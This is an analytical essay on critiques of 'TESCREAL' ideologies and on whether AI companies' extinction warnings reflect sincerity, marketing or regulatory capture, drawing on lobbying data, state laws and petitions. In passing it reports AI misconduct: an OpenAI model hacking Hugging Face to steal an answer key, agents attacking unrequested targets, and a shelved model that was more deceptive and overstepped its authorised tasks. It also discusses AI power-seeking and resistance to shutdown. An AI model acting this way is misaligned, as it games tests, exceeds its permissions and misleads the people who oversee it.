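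Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profit, but says this is only part of the explanation. The two motives probably mattered at different times. In 2010 AGI had no product and almost no respectable backers, so a few believers could decide whether a laboratory existed. Once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, investors could see the commercial appeal without sharing the ideology. Without the bundle, AGI companies would probably still have appeared, but later and with less talk of extinction.

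Gebru and Torres add that people can work on AGI without realising how close they are to these ideologies. This is plausible, since people often absorb the aims of their profession without knowing where those aims came from. But it also means that engineers' denials can't count against the theory. Comparing laboratories would be a fairer test. If laboratories whose founders had no links to the bundle set the same goals as the others and spent as freely to reach them, the ideology would explain little.

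### Members who want opposite things

Yudkowsky wants to halt AGI research indefinitely and would allow military strikes on data centres to enforce a treaty, while Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. Gebru and Torres place both men in the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies and regard their visions of apocalypse and utopia as two sides of the same coin. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

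James Hughes and Eli Sennesh rejected this reasoning in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that Gebru and Torres lump together philosophies with incompatible principles and offer the left a conspiracy theory. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that supports both human enhancement and social equality, so he is defending a left-wing transhumanism that fits the acronym poorly. He and Sennesh repeated the argument in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

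Gebru and Torres describe published books and open friendships, not a secret plan, and they admit that the members quarrel, so calling their account a conspiracy theory goes too far. But it resembles one in that disagreement among the members never counts against it. If a call to ban AGI and a call to build it faster both express the same ideology, the ideology cannot explain why a government chooses one over the other. It could still explain why both camps consider AGI the most important subject in politics, in which case it would influence the agenda more than policy.

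*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) responds to the accelerationist complaint that humanity loses a galaxy with every year of delay by arguing that extinction could lose it the whole cosmos. The paper therefore recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% a century. Torres is right that the two sides imagine the same prize, though they want opposite laws.

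Torres is the bundle's leading critic but, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This position is awkward because it puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on government policy than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

### Critics with other politics

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises many of the same ideas from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and define it by three beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that creates the most total well-being, even if it does so by creating more people. The three beliefs are propositions that someone can accept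 or reject, so the techno-utopian approach is easier to identify in a text than TESCREAL.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers permanent stagnation as well as extinction. Under this definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. They think few people would agree. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

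Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small, wealthy group with unusual values might decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. In a 2024 version of the essay, they call the danger that a remedy will do more harm than good "response risk". Grba's example is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that AI and officials could stop anyone from using a catastrophic invention. Bostrom was describing what might be necessary if such inventions became easy to make, but Grba thinks the idea could still help authoritarian governments.

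Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the question of which future would be best. Policymakers have largely separated the two already. Biden's executive order and California's SB 53 both mention models that evade human control, but neither adopts the strangest part of the techno-utopian approach, which treats slow technological progress as a disaster.

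AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, objects mainly to longtermist reasoning. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but think longtermists treat AGI as inevitable when it should be a choice, and present guesses as measured probabilities. The resulting calculations look neutral but give no proper weight to rights and dignity, which cannot be added up across people as welfare can. The paper also suggests a route to disaster that longtermists tend to neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any serious threat. This is a good point, because being hard to model does not make a danger less likely.

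Loi and colleagues also say that the longtermist framework is designed to override present concerns. That would follow if longtermists acted only on their calculations, but most do not. Brennan notes that Open Philanthropy funds both causes that help people now and causes that help future generations.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, attacks the idea of AGI itself. He made his argument first in a white paper, introduced by the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), and then in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that predictions of doom rest on three fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have goals and a wish to survive, and that superior intelligence will give it unlimited power over the physical world. Mueller fears that belief in such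 a machine will lead people to accept authoritarian control of computing. He would prefer specific rules made by people who know each field. For instance, according to Malone's *AI Existential Threat Debunked*, doctors would regulate medical AI and lawyers would deal with copyright.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also call AGI a myth but fear the opposite result. They say that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

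| Critic | What they fear | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Companies harm marginalised groups and avoid accountability | Systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test |
| Cremer and Kemp | A small elite chooses humanity's risks | More varied methods and democratic deliberation |
| Loi and colleagues | Large sums about the future outweigh people's rights | Assessments of AI's effect on fundamental rights |
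| Mueller | Governments take too much control of computing | Separate rules for each sector |
| Hanna and Bender | Promises of AGI block regulation | Scrutiny of whoever is making the promises |

Mueller and Hanna cannot both be right about the myth's main effect in the same country at the same time. In the United States, Hanna's account fits the federal record through the end of 2026 better. Congress considered a ban on state rules and a power to block models but enacted neither, and officials gained no power over computing of the kind Mueller fears.

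### The arithmetic of future lives

Most of these critics object to one calculation in particular. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes it from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom estimates that an existential catastrophe would cost at least 10^16 human lives, a figure he calls conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. He then considers an action that cuts the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^−8:

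10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

An action that reduced the risk by this tiny amount would thus be worth 100 million lives. The calculation is easy to abuse, because a donor could claim that almost any grant had achieved the reduction, and the change would be too small for anyone to detect.

Bostrom also gives a more extreme version, which Torres quotes. He says that if there is a 1% chance that the future will contain 10^52 digital lives, then cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The figures actually multiply to 10^30, so his answer is too small by a factor of ten billion, yet correcting it would not change anyone's opinion of the argument. That supports AlgorithmWatch's complaint about false precision better than any of the group's own examples.

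But concern about AI does not depend on calculations like these. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, without counting anyone not yet born. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive | Expected lives saved, using Bostrom's 10^16 |
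|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| A tenth of a percentage point | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion. If it cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves living people at an expected cost of $1,250 each, which is less than even the most effective charities spend to save a life. If it cuts the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, the cost rises to $125 million each, which would be a poor use of public money unless future lives count heavily. People therefore need longtermism to justify spending on tiny reductions in risk, but not on large ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model in which a benevolent planner weighs faster economic growth against the danger of an AI takeover. It finds that paying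 to reduce the danger is worthwhile even when the danger is low.

The disagreement is then about how likely the disaster is and how much anyone can do about it. Brennan argues that this was always the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists. Whatever someone's philosophy, whether they put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years. The 1% is a guess, as AlgorithmWatch would point out, but a government that declines to guess still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the probability were close to zero.

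A model on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre shows that high estimates of the danger can weaken the longtermist case. Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, that the present century has a value of *v*, and that each later century is worth *v* more than the one before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth:

*f* × *v* ÷ *r*

If *r* is 20%, removing this century's risk entirely (*f* = 1) is worth five times the value of the present century. If *r* is 0.2%, it is worth 500 times as much. Saving humanity now achieves less if another catastrophe will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Longtermists usually answer that the danger will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or so, but they have to argue for this separately.

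Counting only people now alive, a 20% risk of extinction this century means 1.6 billion expected deaths, and a 0.2% risk means 16 million. Longtermism is therefore least needed to explain the alarm of people who think AI is very likely to kill everyone.

### People outside the movements

The fear that machines will take over is older than all seven movements. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

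Some of the best-known recent warnings also came from outside the ideology. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but changed his mind after seeing what language models could do and considering that many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns. Bengio has said that the progress of ChatGPT made him fear for his children and grandson. Neither Hinton's reasons, which are about how the technology works, nor Bengio's fear for people already alive depends on concern for trillions of future minds.

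They are not completely independent. Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were among early donors to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. Bostrom and others had been making these arguments for years, so the bundle may well have supplied some of the concepts. But the money for LawZero came two years after Bengio's warnings, so it cannot explain them. LeCun, who had access to the same arguments and evidence, thinks the fear of extinction is absurd.

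Surveys show that many AI researchers besides the famous converts share the concern. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on a third. A 5% chance of everyone dying would mean 400 million expected deaths, although the question also covered humanity permanently losing power.

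These figures warrant some caution. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts also has close ties to effective altruism. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so they were not "doomers" in any ordinary sense.

A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, is a more direct test of where the concern comes from. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which is central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to much of the writing on LessWrong. Even if everyone who knew the term agreed, at least 57% of the experts (78 minus 21) agreed without having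 heard of it. The sample was small, and "catastrophic" covers more than extinction, but the bundle's literature seems unlikely to have persuaded people who did not know one of its most basic terms.

Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that their theory is about why companies build AGI, not why scientists fear it. But then describing the fear as part of an ideology would be no reason to dismiss it.

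### What AI was not supposed to do

Some of the critics' arguments rest on claims about what AI cannot do, and several of those claims are now out of date. Mueller called the concept of general intelligence in machines fundamentally flawed. By the end of 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and leading models could write large programs and find security holes in other people's software. Mueller can still say that this is not general intelligence, since there is no agreed definition. But his remedy suggests that abilities will stay within separate sectors, and a regulator who expected that would have been badly prepared for a single model that worried both banks and intelligence agencies.

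Grba sees no reason to believe that software designed to pursue a fixed goal could decide for itself to make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that possibility, because it holds that a system would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face to find an answer key did something similar on a small scale. It didn't need a desire to dominate to do this, and whether it had any desires made no difference to Hugging Face.

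AlgorithmWatch contrasted AI's concrete harms with "imagined catastrophes". Loss of control is now partly a concrete harm, though the incidents so far have fallen far short of extinction. Mueller's warning about unlimited power holds up better, because nothing that happened in 2026 shows that an intelligent system could seize factories or armies merely by being clever. *AI 2027* has to describe years of political manoeuvring before its AI can do so. The incidents do not affect Cremer and Kemp's argument, which concerns who should decide about risk and does not depend on what AI can do.

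Gebru and Torres describe the pursuit of AGI as a diversion from useful research, a claim that is hard to maintain now that general-purpose models produce new mathematics. But they turned out to be right that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast such systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods. An engineer can test a bridge knowing what it has to carry, but a model that can attempt any task at a keyboard may do something that no test anticipated. The models that caused the incidents of July 2026 were being tested at the time.

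## The argument that warnings serve the companies' interests

Many critics think money explains the warnings better than philosophy does. They make three charges, which often get mixed together:

- **Advertising.** A product that might end civilisation must be powerful, so the alarm attracts customers and investors.
- **Exclusion.** Large companies want licences and compulsory tests because smaller rivals could not afford them.
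- **Diversion.** Talk of future catastrophe keeps regulators away from harms that companies could have to answer for now, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

Each charge predicts different behaviour, so one can be right while the others are wrong.

| Charge | What companies should do if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warn around launches and share sales, and stress how capable the product is | Publicising failures that put customers off, or giving up sales |
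| Exclusion | Support expensive rules and oppose exemptions for small companies | Fighting the rules, or asking for exemptions |
| Diversion | Talk most about extinction if they have most to fear from present-day rules | Silence from those companies, or regulators who keep investigating |

### Critics from left and right

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new tactic, which is to say that their own products could one day wipe out civilisation. In his view, this diverts attention from present harms by making them look small, and suggests that only the companies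 that make the technology can control it.

People who agree on little else argue that warnings about AI lead to rules that shut out smaller companies. The computer scientist Deborah Raji objected that only large companies could afford AI licensing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

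Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that several Republican senators took a similar view after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Ted Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect their dominance. Rick Scott recalled businesses asking him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and said they meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd came closer to the charge that the warnings are advertising when he asked whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

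Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending money so fast. They described the companies' plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization" and would rather officials used existing laws.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that how people judge the companies' motives depends partly on how likely they think the danger is. Someone who considers a loss of control almost impossible will naturally look for another reason why an executive keeps mentioning it. The companies' behaviour is a better guide to their motives than these judgements are.

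### Diversion and the tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril says that official documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. The Obama White House's main report on AI in 2016 did mention the possibility of human extinction, but it concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy, so he is right that officials took the subject more seriously by 2023.

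His explanation for the change is less convincing. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one, and suspects they really wanted to escape the EU AI Act. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the leading laboratories, didn't sign that letter. The Act also passed with its rules on hiring, loans and schools in place. The European Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, when officials were more worried about competitiveness than extinction.

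Kayser-Bril also observes that even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how original the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be a sign that the strategy is bad. If exaggerating a product's dangers helped companies avoid regulation, some older industry would probably have tried it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, talks about extinction less than Anthropic does. By this argument Meta should talk about it more, because the company has faced far more litigation over present harms. When Meta and YouTube went to court in 2026 over claims that they had designed addictive products, their experts said, as tobacco companies once did, that the evidence was too weak.

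Regulators have not stopped looking at existing liabilities either. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents. This is fairly good evidence against complete diversion, but it doesn't rule out partial diversion, since the same investigators might otherwise have been working on biased hiring software.

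### Which companies supported binding rules

Large AI companies have usually disagreed about safety rules, though most of them should support such rules if they use them to exclude rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on safety plans and liability that Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

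The next year, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, the narrower law on safety plans and incident reports, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom, urging him not to adopt rules that might drive start-ups out of California. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that the letter did not name the bill. It also quotes Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who called the letter "filled with misleading garbage".

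The details of SB 53 count against Sacks's version of the charge. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $20 million a year. Without the exemption, a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40% of it on compliance, which could well ruin the company. With the exemption, the smallest company covered would spend 4%, and Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, would spend about 0.3%. A company trying to get rid of start-ups would have wanted the law without the exemption.

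In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei gave two reasons for supporting it: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." His concern about being accused suggests that critics of regulatory capture had already influenced what the company asked for.

The exclusion charge is stronger when it concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. Developers of open models would find this rule harder to comply with than Anthropic would, because a company that sells access to its model can withdraw it,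 but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks made this objection in defence of both start-ups and open models.

Willison noted that Anthropic has said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Someone who sincerely feared that criminals would misuse a model would also worry about being unable to recall it, so the proposal reveals little about the company's motives.

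Other leading figures in the industry have fought binding rules. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, describes OpenAI's efforts to have federal law override state laws. According to the tracker, Lehane's backup plan is to promote weaker laws in large states to serve as a national standard. In May 2026 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly joined Sacks in persuading Trump to abandon the first version of his order on testing. If expensive rules protect large companies, Musk and Zuckerberg were arguing against their own interests.

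### What the companies spent on lobbying

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts the second-quarter figures at $1.97 million and $1.2 million. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

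These are still small sums for the industry. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The companies that warn most about extinction are not the biggest spenders, so the warnings are less likely to be the industry's main political strategy.

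The lobbying totals do not show what a company wanted. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Limits on chip exports could keep dangerous technology from an authoritarian government, and they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### The employees' petition

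On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

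The petition soon passed 1,200 signatures. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The petition says that AI could develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" but does not mention extinction. In thezvi's view, this restraint helped it attract so many people. It also makes the petition fairly weak advertising for the companies, although investors may have liked the statement that companies could be close to automating AI research.

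Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of those two companies therefore risked little by signing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than if their employers had objected. Two years earlier, AI workers wrote in another letter that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", The Hill reported.

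### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

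He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

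Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sacks replied that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should do it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his demand that they stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks thought product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker, would discipline the companies well enough. The EU extends strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so liability is a poor protection against the catastrophe Amodei described.

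Sacks was right that a request for a joint slowdown proves little. In an invented example, two companies compete for $30 billion in sales. Racing costs each company $10 billion, and going slowly costs $4 billion. If they move at the same speed, they split the sales equally, but a company that races against a slow rival gets $24 billion of them. The table shows one company's profit under these figures.

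| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | $11 billion | $2 billion |
| Company races | $14 billion | $5 billion |

The company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both slowed down, $11 billion each instead of $5 billion. These figures don't account for any danger. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore ask for the same agreement to slow down as companies that were terrified, and would give the same reason for not slowing down alone. Amodei's remark that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" is consistent with either motive.

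The commitment to evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic made it without waiting for its rivals, and evaluators may find things a company would prefer to hide. How much better depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's permission. Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei gave as an example.

### What warnings and delays cost

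Some warnings have come at convenient moments for the companies that issued them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that Anthropic filed draft paperwork for a public share sale in early June 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 around the time Amodei published his policy essay. But when a company launches models and raises money all year, almost any warning it publishes will come close to a launch or a funding round.

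A company can also lose sales when officials believe its product is dangerous. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April led the Trump administration to oversee releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that over the following months Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic may not have foreseen these restrictions in April, but it continued to issue warnings afterwards.

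OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet for long, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it first appears, even though a model that steals the answers to a test would alarm buyers.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No law required the delay, and a reputation for deceiving users does not help sell a model. But a company unconcerned with humanity's survival might have made the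 same decision, because customers dislike software that deceives them and regulators were already watching. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Individuals have lost more than companies. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. They dispute this, and Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. If the researchers are right, the company wanted to control who gave warnings and to whom, which would fit the advertising charge better than anything in its public statements. The willingness of these individuals to take risks is evidence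 that they are sincere, but it is not evidence that their employers are.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes a third possibility besides pure sincerity and pure tactics. In parts of the American South, the law banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other to support the same law. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers gave them money or other help.

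The party with a financial interest in a rule often has the most influence on its details. In the 1970s, environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and miners of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. Congress and regulators required new power stations to install equipment that removed sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. This protected the miners' jobs but was an expensive way to clean the air.

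The model explains some things about AI that the simpler accounts do not. If the warnings were purely tactical, it would be hard to explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why Anthropic asked for an exemption that helped start-ups. OpenAI's conduct is hard to explain by sincerity alone, because its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction and its lobbyists then opposed the California bill that took that risk most seriously. If both beliefs and interests matter, there should be real concern about the danger, and rules that the concerned companies can accept. That is roughly what has happened in American states, where laws on the most advanced AI models mostly require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

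But the model fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry as a whole. Yandle's bootleggers wanted the ban, whereas most large AI companies have tried to weaken or prevent the rules. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were also separate groups, while Amodei could be both and may not know which of his motives is stronger.

The same analysis applies to opponents of regulation. Some sincerely believe that rules would stifle competition, and others have invested in companies that the rules would restrict. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of the 13 members of the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, are executives or investors with large AI interests. Almost any policy benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary is not enough to show that its supporters are insincere.

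### Evidence that would separate the motives

Several of the facts that critics and defenders cite most often are consistent with every explanation of the companies' warnings. Whether a company was motivated by fear of AI or by greed, it would spend more on lobbying as regulation approached, prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, endorse a mild petition and ask for a slowdown that binds its rivals.

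A company's motives would be clearer from its response to a rule that would end its lead. Suppose Congress proposed that the most advanced developer pause until outside evaluators were satisfied, while companies a year behind carried on. A leader that mainly feared catastrophe might accept this, since weaker models are less dangerous, but one that mainly wanted to protect its position would support a pause only if it applied to everyone.

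One way to test the charge that warnings are advertising is to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them. If Anthropic or OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will have to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. If the warnings are dramatic in its essays but bland in its prospectus, that would suggest the essays are marketing.

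Internal documents would be the best evidence for diversion. Historians can describe the tobacco industry's strategy with confidence because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. No comparable memo has become public in which an AI company proposes talking about extinction to weaken the EU AI Act or distract the authorities. The subpoenas of October 2026 concern security incidents, so they may not uncover such a memo even if it exists. The private emails that have become public show OpenAI's founders discussing the danger in 2015, when they had no product to advertise and no regulator to distract. But those emails cannot show why the lobbyists the company hired years later say what they say.
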